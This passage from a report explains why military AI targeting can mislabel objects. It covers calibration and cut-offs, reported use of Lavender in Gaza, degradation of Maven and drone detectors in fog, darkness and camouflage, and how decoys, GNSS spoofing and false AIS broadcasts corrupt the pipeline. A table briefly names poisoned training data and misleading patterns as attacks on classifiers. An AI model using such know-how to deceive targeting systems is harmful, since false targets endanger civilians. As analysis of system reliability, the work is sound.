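The ECE can also be small even when the few highest scores have large errors. Suppose a new batch of 10,000 labels comes from an area where launchers are more common. The classifier gives 200 vehicles, or 2% of the batch, a launcher score of 0.95, but only 60% of those labels are right. All the other scores are perfectly calibrated. The ECE is then 0.02 × 0.35, or 0.007.

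An analyst who trusted the scores would expect 10 false targets among the 200 vehicles, but there are 80. If the military strikes only vehicles that score 0.95 or more, every vehicle it strikes is in the one bin where the scores are wrong, and the thousands of well-calibrated low scores do nothing to reduce the number of false targets.

An almost harmless error could produce the same ECE. If all 10,000 launcher scores were too high by 0.007, the ECE would also be 0.007, but only vehicles within 0.007 of the cut-off would change labels. Unlike ECE, the maximum calibration error would distinguish the two cases, since it would be 0.35 in the earlier case and 0.007 in this one. However, it is harder to estimate because the worst bin may contain few examples. A test set of 500 labels with the same 2% share would have only ten labels at 0.95. If six of those were right, the true accuracy at that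 score could plausibly be from about 30% to 85%.

Ranking targets by score makes the problem worse. Some launcher scores are too high and some too low, and the ones that are too high are more likely to reach the top of the list. A commander who works down the list therefore tends to find fewer real launchers than the scores imply, even if the errors cancel out over the whole list.

### Cut-offs and the cost of mistakes

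The right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that an object is a target, F the cost of acting against something that is not a target, and M the cost of leaving a real target alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

**p > F / (F + M)**

If a false target and a missed target are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a false target is nine times as bad as a missed one, the cut-off is 0.9. Anyone who lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 is implicitly treating a false target as only four times as bad.

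The Pentagon-funded paper *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) assigns penalties to the decisions of an imaginary surveillance drone. The drone looks for enemy military vehicles, and each time a vehicle comes into view, the drone's software must decide whether to follow it or keep scanning the area. The penalties are invented numbers, and only their relative sizes matter.

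| The vehicle is really | Cost of following it | Cost of continuing to scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly military | 50 | 0 |
| Enemy military | 0 | 100 |
| Civilian | 75 | 0 |

If a vehicle can only be enemy or civilian, the drone should follow it when the probability that it is an enemy exceeds 75/175, or about 0.43. If the vehicle can only be enemy or friendly, the cut-off is 50/150, or about 0.33.

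Suppose that a vehicle has a 40% chance of being an enemy and a 60% chance of being civilian. Following it has an expected loss of 0.60 × 75, or 45, and scanning has an expected loss of 0.40 × 100, or 40, so the drone should keep scanning. If the classifier overestimates the chance of an enemy by just 0.05, giving a score of 0.45, the software calculates an expected loss of about 41 for following and 45 for scanning, so the drone follows the vehicle instead.

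The drone can make the wrong choice even if the enemy probability is exactly right, because the choice also depends on how the remaining probability is split between friendly and civilian. If the enemy probability is 0.40 and the rest is split equally, the expected loss from following is 37.5 and the drone should follow. If the rest is 0.10 friendly and 0.50 civilian, the expected loss rises to 42.5 and it should not. A classifier that confuses friendly trucks with civilian ones can therefore send the drone after the wrong vehicles.

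If 1,000 vehicles have the 40% chance and the 0.45 score, the drone follows all of them, including 600 civilian vehicles, when it should have followed none. Yet the average cost per vehicle, using the table's values, rises only from 40 to 45. Any small error near a cut-off has a similarly small effect, because the two choices have almost the same average cost there. This holds only if the costs in the table are right. If following a civilian is really much worse than 75, the cut-off was too low to begin with, and the software will count a serious harm as a minor one.

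These weights for the two kinds of error apply to following a vehicle, and a decision to attack would need very different ones. If a commander considered hitting a civilian vehicle 19 times as bad as letting a launcher go, the cut-off for attacking would be 0.95. The 200 vehicles that scored 0.95 in the earlier batch would just reach it. Since only 60% of them are launchers, attacking one has an expected harm of 0.4 × 19, or 7.6, compared with 0.6 for holding fire. So even with an ECE of 0.007, a decision rule can make the much worse choice 200 times. The law of war also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, a duty that no set of weights captures.

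### Lavender

The best-known reports of a military applying a cut-off to people concern Lavender, software the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023. Abraham (2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They told him that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it made "errors" in about 10% of cases.

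According to Abraham's sources, the software rated almost everyone in Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million people, from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff randomly checked several hundred of the people it had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the software. The people it wrongly marked included police, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who had the same name as a militant or a phone that had once belonged to one.

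The check as described measured precision, since staff sampled only people the software had selected. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, a false-alarm rate of less than 0.2% of Gaza's population. If the sample contained 300 people, an error rate anywhere from about 7% to 13% would fit the result, which would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people listed by mistake.

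There are better reasons to doubt that the 10% error rate held for the whole list. One officer told Abraham that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the 37,000 was a peak that depended on where the army set the threshold. Lowering the threshold usually increases the share of targets that are wrong, and Abraham does not report which threshold the sample used. It is also unclear what counted as "correct". Staff checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, and a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its training data included civil defence workers. If the staff used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

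The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), based on the same interviews, gives the pre-war US and Israeli estimate of Hamas's military wing as 25,000 to 30,000 people, a base rate of slightly over 1% of the population. If 90% of the 37,000 were militants, the list contained 33,300 of them, more than the highest estimate even if the software missed nobody. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, and the estimate may have been too low. Otherwise, either the error rate at the peak was above 10% or the army was counting people outside the military wing.

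The Israeli military denies the central claims. Its statement to The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. The military says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

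Fortune (2024) reported that it could not verify the officers' accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by an analyst at the British defence think tank, concluded that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. Abraham also obtained evidence that does not depend on the six officers: footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, and said that his unit then chose a threshold. The lecture is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that such prediction takes place. However, it doesn't show how the army used the ratings after October 2023, and the speaker stressed that people make the final decisions.

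Later work has added testimony and argument. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary named after the army's abbreviation for collateral damage, which they describe in *‘NAZA’* (2026). It draws on testimony from 24 anonymous members of the Israeli military and intelligence services, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026) reports that the military disputes the film's allegations. In an interview the same month, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found Lavender in violation of international humanitarian law, which is a legal conclusion and not a new measurement of the error rate.

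The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* objects that calculating collateral damage is not evidence of targeting civilians, and notes that even in Abraham's 2024 report a strike still depended on such a calculation. This is a fair point about intent, but it does little to address misidentification. A collateral damage estimate counts only the people around the target, on the assumption that the target is a militant, so it does not count a civilian whom Lavender wrongly marked as one.

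Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical essay in +972 Magazine, argues that speed was the greater danger. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the war's first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. The number of false targets is the number of labels multiplied by the share that are wrong, so volume can outweigh an improvement in precision. If software cut the error rate from 20% to 10% but increased the number of strikes fivefold, there would be two and a half times as many wrong strikes.

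### When small errors do little harm

Small errors reduce precision less where targets are common. When half the vehicles are launchers, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3% lowers precision, the share of launcher labels that are correct, only from 99% to 97%. It still adds 100 false targets per 10,000 vehicles.

Errors in scores far from the cut-off also do little harm. Canal and colleagues point out that a score needs to be well calibrated only near the value where it would change the decision. The drone's cut-off is 0.43, so if a vehicle scores 0.05 but should score 0.10, the drone won't follow it either way. This no longer holds if someone moves the cut-off, as Abraham's source described, if several units use the same scores with different cut-offs, or if people use the scores to rank targets.

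An independent check later in the pipeline can remove most false targets. Suppose an analyst uses a different source of information to check every vehicle the system labelled a launcher in the original example, and correctly accepts 95% of the launchers but wrongly accepts 5% of the other vehicles. About 90 launchers remain at either false-alarm rate. At the 1% rate, about 5 false targets also remain, and precision rises from 49% to 95%. At the 3% rate, about 15 false targets remain, and precision rises from 24% to 86%.

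The check works only if false targets usually fail it. For junior suspects, Abraham's sources said, officers typically spent about 20 seconds confirming that the person Lavender had marked was a man. That would not catch a common mistake one source described, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

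## How weather, distance and sensor faults degrade identification

A classifier can use only what the sensor recorded. Distance, weather and camouflage remove detail from the recording, and sensor faults can distort the recording or assign it the wrong location. The classifier's scores across the possible classes still add up to 1, whether the image is sharp or almost blank.

### Distance, haze and cover

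Each pixel of a camera covers a fixed angle, so the width it covers grows in proportion to distance. If that angle is 0.05 milliradians (thousandths of a radian), a pixel covers 20 centimetres at 4 km, and a launcher 10 metres long and 3 metres high fills about 750 pixels. The same launcher fills about 190 pixels at 8 km and only 47 at 16 km. At 16 km, a launch tube one metre thick, which may be all that distinguishes the launcher from a crane lorry, is little more than one pixel wide. Zooming in puts more pixels on the launcher but narrows the area in view, so a system that searches a wide area often has few pixels per object.

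Haze, smoke and dust reduce contrast. They block some of the light from the object and scatter other light into the camera:

**recorded brightness = t × true brightness + (1 − t) × haze brightness**

Here t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The haze adds the same amount of light to the object and to the ground beside it, so the difference in brightness between them shrinks to t times its original size. In even haze, t falls exponentially with distance. If half the light gets through 5 km of haze, a quarter gets through 10 km. Software can increase the contrast, but this amplifies the camera's random noise by the same factor.

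Trees, nets and snow completely hide parts of a vehicle, and snow also changes the background. An unusual viewing angle can hide the same parts, and it sharply reduced accuracy in Shaya's radar experiments. Camouflage deliberately combines several of these effects by matching the vehicle's colour to the ground and breaking up its outline.

### Cameras in smoke, fog and low light

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) measured how such conditions affect software that looks for missing people in drone images. They trained three detectors of different designs on clear daylight images from two data sets, then simulated nine kinds of degradation at three strengths each, including smoke, dust, rain and low light. They chose each detector's cut-off on clear images and kept it fixed, as a search team in the field would have to.

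Rain did little harm, reducing the detectors' *recall*, the share of people they found, by at most 11% on one of the data sets. In the darkest simulated images, none of the three detectors found anyone in either data set. These images had about 4.5% of the original light, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe as a dim dusk exposure, not darkness. Lowering the confidence cut-off would not have solved the problem, because a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off also collapsed. On 300 real night images from drones, the software found 2 of 759 people. Training on milder low-light images raised recall in the darkest simulated images by 0.06 to 0.19 but did not help on the real ones.

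Loss of contrast alone does not predict how badly a detector will perform. Images with the heaviest smoke and the heaviest dust had almost the same contrast, but one detector found 39% of the people through the smoke and only 6% through the dust. The simulated dust differed from the smoke in colour and had a coarse grain. An operator therefore cannot tell from how hazy an image looks whether the detector still works on it.

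Fog can make a detector fail abruptly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten grades of simulated fog to footage of drones filmed from the ground. They measured performance by mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. The score of a detector trained on clear footage fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, with most of the loss in light to moderate fog. In one example frame, the detector found the drone in the two lightest grades, with falling confidence, and missed it in the other eight.

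A test that compares only "clear" with "foggy" could therefore pass a system that fails when the fog gets slightly thicker. The 96% probably overstates the effect of real fog, because the simulated fog was thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. Training on a mixture of clear and foggy images raised the score by up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the score in clear air by 9.1%. The detector still failed in the thickest fog.

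Bad weather also degrades detection of some objects more than others. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors trained on clear daytime road scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Detection of buses and trucks worsened much more than detection of cars. An average over all vehicles would hide this difference, and truck-sized vehicles are the ones a military most needs to tell apart.

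### Infrared and radar

A thermal infrared camera records the heat objects emit, so it works in complete darkness. Its contrast depends on how much a vehicle's temperature differs from that of its surroundings. A launcher with a warm engine stands out from cold ground, but one that has been parked for hours may not. Metal and soil warm and cool at different speeds, so their temperatures often cross in the morning and evening. Around those times, a parked vehicle can almost vanish from the image.

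Weather degrades infrared images too. *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024) reports that heavy showers degraded images from a shipboard infrared camera roughly in proportion to the showers' intensity, and that smoke and fog also degraded them. According to reports cited by Levy Birkental and colleagues, dense fog and light rain or drizzle made both ordinary and thermal cameras much less effective when drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours. A thermal camera therefore can't always back up an ordinary one in bad weather. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting on Maven, attributes Maven's ability to work through cloud to radar and infrared together, but most of that ability comes from radar because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared.

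Radar has other weaknesses. Its images contain no colour or paint markings, and metal objects of similar shape can return similar echoes. Heavy rain weakens the echoes at short wavelengths. In synthetic aperture radar, movement also puts objects in the wrong place. The software works out where an object lies along the aircraft's flight path from small changes in the frequency of its echoes, but the object's own motion changes that frequency as well. The resulting shift is

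**shift = distance to the object × (object's speed towards or away from the radar / aircraft's speed)**

If an aircraft flies at 200 metres per second and a lorry 10 km away drives towards it at 10 metres per second, a radar that is working correctly shows the lorry 500 metres from its true position, perhaps in a field or among the buildings of a village. The lorry usually looks smeared as well. Software can correct the shift if it has measured the lorry's speed in some other way.

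### Pointing, timing and position errors

A system calculates a target's coordinates from the aircraft's position, the direction the sensor points, the distance to the object and the time of each measurement. An error in any of these puts the target in the wrong place on the map, even if the system labels it correctly.

If a sensor points slightly away from its recorded direction, the sideways error at the target grows with distance. For small angles, this error is roughly the distance times the angle in radians, so a pointing error of 1 milliradian produces a sideways error of about 10 metres at 10 km. A knock to the mounting or a slight bend from heat can be enough to cause a pointing error this large.

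| Fault | Calculation | Error at the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera points 1 milliradian off, target 10 km away | 10,000 m × 0.001 | 10 m |
| Recorded heading is 1 degree off, target 10 km away | 10,000 m × 0.0175 | 175 m |
| Position and image times differ by 0.1 seconds, aircraft flies at 100 m/s | 100 m/s × 0.1 s | 10 m |
| Aircraft's recorded position is 15 m off | Passes straight to the target | 15 m |

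Vertical angular errors are worse if the camera looks down at a shallow angle and the software calculates the position from where the line of sight meets the ground. The position error is then the distance times the angular error, divided by the sine of the depression angle. At 10 km, an error of 1 milliradian moves the point by 20 metres if the camera looks down at 30 degrees, and by 58 metres at 10 degrees.

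Random errors partly cancel out if the system averages many measurements. But a misaligned sensor mounting produces the same error each time, so a hundred measurements will cluster tightly around the wrong location. An error of twenty metres can shift the location from a barracks to the house next door, or from a launcher to the lorry parked beside it.

Such faults can also change the label the system gives a target. Software calculates a vehicle's length by multiplying the number of pixels it spans by the angle per pixel and the distance. If the recorded distance is 20% too long, a 10-metre lorry will appear to be 12 metres long, which may match a launcher better than a lorry.

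Complete failures are easier to notice than partial ones. Wright explains that a ship's built-in tests generally check for defined failures, so they tend to miss a sensor that still works but has drifted, aged or moved out of alignment. Error-correcting software can also hide the early stages of a fault. In one of Wright's experiments, electromagnetic interference with a ship's heading sensor made the radar picture jitter and swing wildly. A crew would see that at once, but a steady heading error of one degree would be harder to notice because it puts every object in the wrong place while the picture stays steady.

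The journalist Katrina Manson told The Wire China that on vessels with only one camera, a drop of sea spray can disrupt the software's tracking.

### Why accuracy and calibration can fail separately

A degraded image may not lower the classifier's top score. In the earlier softmax example, a launcher's raw numbers were 2.8 for "missile launcher", 0.9 for "fuel truck" and 0 for "bus", which gave a top score of 0.83. Suppose snow covers the launch tubes, so that the vehicle looks like a long lorry with a rounded load, and the raw numbers become 0.5, 2.8 and 0. The classifier now labels it a fuel truck with a score of 0.86. The scores would even out only if the snow moved all three raw numbers closer together, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that.

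Lehmann and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence under simulated cloud, where confidence scores fell much more slowly than accuracy. In the fog experiment, confidence did fall as the fog thickened. But a detector reports only objects that score above the cut-off, so it stopped reporting the drones.

Calibration can also stay good while accuracy gets worse. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, detectors from the widely used YOLO family kept a low calibration error in every kind of weather, although the weather reduced detection of some vehicles. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an earlier study of street scenes with simulated fog, in which adjusting the confidence scores improved calibration but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. An adjusted score can correctly show that a label is doubtful, but it cannot restore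 image detail lost to fog.

The usual calibration measure for detectors leaves out objects that get no box, which may explain some of these results. Suppose haze over the 10,000 vehicles of the running example lowers the detection rate from 95% to 48% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The pipeline now labels 48 launchers and about 50 other vehicles as launchers, so precision is still 49%. If the average score is also still 0.49, the labels will look as well calibrated as before, even though the pipeline misses 52 launchers instead of 5.

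Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this kind of failure silent, because an empty result looks the same whether nobody is there or the software cannot detect the people who are. Suppose there is an even chance that a civilian is in a courtyard next to a target, and that in daylight the software detects a person who is there 95% of the time and falsely reports one 1% of the time when nobody is. The likelihood ratio of an empty result is then 0.05 divided by 0.99, or about 0.05, so by Bayes' rule the chance that someone is there falls from 50% to about 5%. If the software cannot detect people at all at dusk, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the chance stays at 50%. Staff who read both results as "no civilians seen" would wrongly treat the dusk result as evidence that no civilian is there.

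Moore (2023) argued in *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge*, a concept paper from Carnegie Mellon University, that even slight changes in objects or surroundings can make battlefield vision software inaccurate and miscalibrated, and that most such systems did not measure their own uncertainty. Commanders may therefore have no warning when identification becomes less reliable.

### Maven's published accuracy figures

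The best-known figures on how conditions affect a real targeting system come from Pentagon data on Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they describe software that is now at least two years old. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

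The available accounts give few details about how the Pentagon measured these percentages. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that they came from tests and that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that used Maven in live-fire exercises. None of the accounts gives the number of images or defines a correct identification. If the percentages are the share of real targets that Maven found, they leave out false alarms. With the running example's 100 launchers and a 1% false-alarm rate, a detection rate of 60% would give a precision of 38%, and a rate of 30% would give 23%. If the percentages are instead the share of Maven's labels that were right, they are already precision figures.

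The accounts also disagree about what caused the fall below 30%. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) links it to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. It separately lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as problems for Maven. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* instead reports that the training data emphasised deserts and the success rate dropped elsewhere.

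Manson's account to The Wire China supports the second version. Once the software worked reasonably well in deserts, the military used it in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, and accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, it could not recognise tanks or objects in snow, or distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets, and detection scores fell to 10–30%. The scores began to recover after the military collected new satellite images and had its suppliers retrain the software. Some of this retraining happened overnight, Manson said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

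The recovery after retraining suggests that much of the loss came from distribution shift. Retraining can teach a classifier what a tank looks like in snow, but it would have helped much less if snow and cloud had hidden the tanks, because it cannot restore detail that the sensor never recorded.

Manson also said that the Maven team had struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% may therefore apply only to the analysts and images in one test. Other early figures are just as hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a report that the first software was about 80% accurate a week into combat trials in the Middle East. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that more than half of the software's detections in the early deployment in Somalia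 were wrong. The conditions differed, but even the same software could produce both figures if the objects it looked for were rare.

No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has by all accounts improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it is describing the whole platform and gives no accuracy rate. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's computer-vision work, has accredited one of its Maven models under formal evaluation criteria, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation means that the model met a standard, but outsiders can't learn from it how often the model is wrong. Newer figures are most likely to be in the Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration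 of Maven* (2026), but that report is classified, including its single recommendation.

Later disclosures by officials and reporters suggest that new surroundings remain difficult for the software. The military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels in 2023, and its software can now sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. Major General Patrick Ellis told Breaking Defense (2025) that soldiers in an Army exercise that year spent a week training software on the old vehicles they use as targets in the exercise area. The software then labelled one of them a tank, which led to an order to fire. Breaking Defense later reported that the Army still hoped to have the software distinguish between several targets. The test was easy because the software had trained for a week on the same vehicles in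 the same place, and an enemy's vehicles are seldom available for such training.

### Camouflaged equipment in Ukraine

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. "Automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets," he said in a March 2026 Air Force Times article. He attributed this to camouflage, which all the targets still have. He considered automatic targeting effective in massive offensives, where targets are not camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company interviewed for the article said it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

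Matviyuk's figure is a practitioner's estimate, not a test result, and "capture" could mean that the software finds a target or stays locked on to one. Livingstone writes that the Pentagon's figures for Maven support his estimate, but the numbers, though similar, measure different things. Maven's 60% was an overall rate, and its worst results came in bad conditions or unfamiliar terrain, whereas Matviyuk was describing an enemy who hides.

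Camouflage mainly causes missed targets, but it also makes the remaining labels less reliable. If nets cut the detection rate in the running example from 95% to 45% and the false-alarm rate stays at 1%, the pipeline correctly labels 45 launchers and mislabels 99 other vehicles as launchers. Precision falls from 49% to 31%. A unit that lowers its cut-off to find the hidden launchers will add false targets, because civilian vehicles under trees, tarpaulins or snow can look like camouflaged launchers.

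## How spoofing and decoys feed false evidence into the pipeline

Besides using camouflage to remove evidence from the pipeline, an adversary can add false evidence, for example by parking a dummy launcher in a field or making a ship's receiver report the wrong position. *Spoofing* means giving a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. The table lists five kinds of deception by the point where each enters the pipeline.

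| Deception | Point of entry | Probability it corrupts | What the next step wrongly concludes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False satellite-navigation signal | The receiver that gives a drone, aircraft or ship its position | That a reported position is close to the true one | A correctly labelled object is somewhere it is not |
| False identity broadcast | Radio messages in which ships and aircraft give their identity and position | That a message comes from the vessel it names | A hostile ship is neutral, or a ship exists where there is none |
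| Physical decoy | The scene in front of the sensor | That something other than a target produces a target's reading | The decoy is a target and, after a strike, a destroyed one |
| Misleading pattern | The classifier, through an accurate image | That an object gets the right label | A launcher is a fuel truck, or the reverse |
| Poisoned training data | The classifier's weights, before anyone uses it | The score itself, as an estimate of how likely the label is to be right | A score is reliable because the classifier passed its tests |

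### Why past error rates stop being a guide

Engineers can measure how often fog or sensor noise causes a false alarm and expect a similar rate in similar conditions. But an adversary chooses which objects the system gets wrong, and where and when, so a false-alarm rate measured on scenes without decoys does not predict the rate in scenes with them.

Take a classifier much better than the earlier one. It still detects 95% of launchers but mislabels only 1 in 1,000 other vehicles, so a launcher label has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.001, or 950. Among the 10,000 vehicles it labels 95 launchers and about 10 other vehicles, a precision of 91%. Now let f be this ordinary false-alarm rate and s the share of non-targets that are perfect decoys, which always get a launcher label. Then

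**P(reading given not a target) = (1 − s) × f + s**

If s is 0.02, 198 of the 9,900 non-targets are decoys. The formula gives a false-positive rate of 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02, or about 0.021, and the likelihood ratio falls from 950 to about 45. The pipeline now labels 208 non-targets as launchers, along with the 95 real ones, and precision drops to 31%.

| Decoys among the 9,900 non-targets | Likelihood ratio of a launcher label | False targets | Precision |
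| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 950 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 473 | 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 157 | 60 | 61% |
| 198 | 45 | 208 | 31% |
| 500 | 18 | 509 | 16% |

Making the classifier better at recognising genuine lorries and buses hardly helps. Even if it never mislabelled one, precision with 198 decoys would be only 32%, because the decoys alone limit the likelihood ratio to 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. Only a sensor reading that differs between a decoy and a launcher can raise that limit.

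Decoys do not lower the classifier's confidence scores. If the vehicles it labelled as launchers averaged 0.91 before the decoys arrived, they will average about the same afterwards, even though fewer than a third of them are now launchers. This makes the classifier badly overconfident without any change to its software.

Decoys also protect real launchers by making correct labels less believable. Staff who know about the 198 decoys should give every launcher label, including the 95 correct ones, a 31% chance of being right, and may reasonably hold fire. UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* reports an inflatable-tank maker's claim that such doubt slows decisions even when a drone operator correctly suspects a decoy. The maker has an interest in promoting decoys, but the arithmetic supports the claim.

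### False positions

Jamming drowns out satellite-navigation signals, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground. The receiver usually loses its position, and the crew can see that it has. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, and the receiver may report a wrong position with no sign of a fault.

A pipeline is poorly prepared for spoofing because satellite navigation is normally accurate. In Finland the horizontal error of GPS is mostly 1 to 3 metres, according to *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* (2024, updated May 2026) by Traficom, the Finnish transport agency. Software that expects errors of a few metres treats an error of 500 metres as practically impossible. If spoofing shifts a drone's position by 500 metres, the coordinates of everything it detects shift by the same amount, but the labels and their scores don't change. A check against a no-strike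 list will then compare the wrong location with a listed hospital's.

Most public evidence comes from civilian ships and aircraft. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) that many ships use only the original civilian GPS signal, which is simple to jam or spoof. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate. The civilian figures therefore show how much interference exists in an area, but not how often it misleads a targeting system.

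Interference in the Gulf rose sharply when the war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. The shipping publication Lloyd's List counted 559 affected ships for March 7, up from 283 on the first day. The ship-tracking analysis company Windward counted more than 1,650 for March 7. *Why have 1,000 ships at times lost their GPS in the Mideast?* (Couronne and Malsang, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate of about 1,000, roughly half the vessels in the area. The counts probably differ threefold because the sources define an affected ship differently. All three sources describe jamming, but Windward also found ships that appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land, so some of the systems were giving false positions.

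The interference has continued. UKMTO, the British naval office that relays warnings to merchant ships, said in its August *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) that reports of interference were below their March peak and that physical attacks were the greater concern. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) still reported up to 1,000 affected ships a day in November.

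In the Baltic region, official counts go back further but combine jamming with spoofing. Traficom received 61 reports from aviation in 2022, 2,800 in 2024 and 1,704 in 2025. The agency narrowed its reporting criteria in May 2024, so the drop doesn't show that interference decreased. It received another 940 in the first four months of 2026, a faster rate than in 2025. In Swedish airspace, incidents rose from 55 in 2023 to 733 in 2025 as of August 18, according to AFP's *Sharp rise in GPS jamming in aviation over Baltic Sea*. Sweden's Transport Agency said the interference came from Russian territory.

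Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, tried to detect spoofing specifically. They used messages collected between mid-December 2025 and mid-February 2026 from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity, position and speed. Their software first looks for jumps in position that no ship could make and discards those that resemble transmission errors. It then keeps a jump only if at least two ships jump from roughly the same area, typically within 10 km of each other, to positions within about 10 metres of each other. Receivers that accept the same false signal should calculate almost the same position, whereas unrelated faults would rarely produce positions so close together.

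The software found repeated jumps in ships' reported positions near Kaliningrad and St Petersburg in the Baltic, Novorossiysk and Sevastopol in the Black Sea, and Murmansk. Ships in the Israeli harbour of Haifa often appeared near an airport in Jordan. Around Kaliningrad and Novorossiysk, many ships seemed to sail the same smooth circles. Winkel and colleagues suggest that whoever sent the signals may have wanted these tracks to look like ordinary ship movements. A test for impossible jumps would catch the start of such a track but not the circling that follows.

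The method cannot detect the spoofing of a single ship, and it flagged daily jumps around Amsterdam that were probably data faults. Even when it detects spoofing correctly, the ship's true position often remains unknown, as it did for ships that appeared to jump to Novorossiysk. AIS data alone also cannot prove that spoofing took place or identify who was responsible.

Widespread interference also makes an impossible position nearly useless as evidence about a ship's intentions. Suppose that in peacetime 20% of smugglers report an impossible position to hide, and only 0.1% of honest ships do so because of a fault. The likelihood ratio is 200, so an analyst would be right to investigate. If interference then gives half of all ships an impossible position, about 60% of smugglers and 50% of honest ships will report one, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2. Software that still uses the peacetime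 ratio will flag about half of honest ships as suspicious.

### False identities

People can also send false AIS messages on purpose, with or without a ship. In November 2026 a very large Iranian oil tanker called the Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared on tracking websites and seemed to sail past the US naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reported that the tanker had no International Maritime Organization number, which a ship keeps for its working life, no earlier voyages and no entry on several other tracking services. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reported that satellite images showed no vessel making those movements.

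At about the same time, President Trump threatened to sink any Iranian ship that tried to break the blockade. Software that matches broadcasts with radar returns could attach the phantom ship's name to a real tanker nearby. It would then identify that tanker as hostile, even though the radar had measured it correctly.

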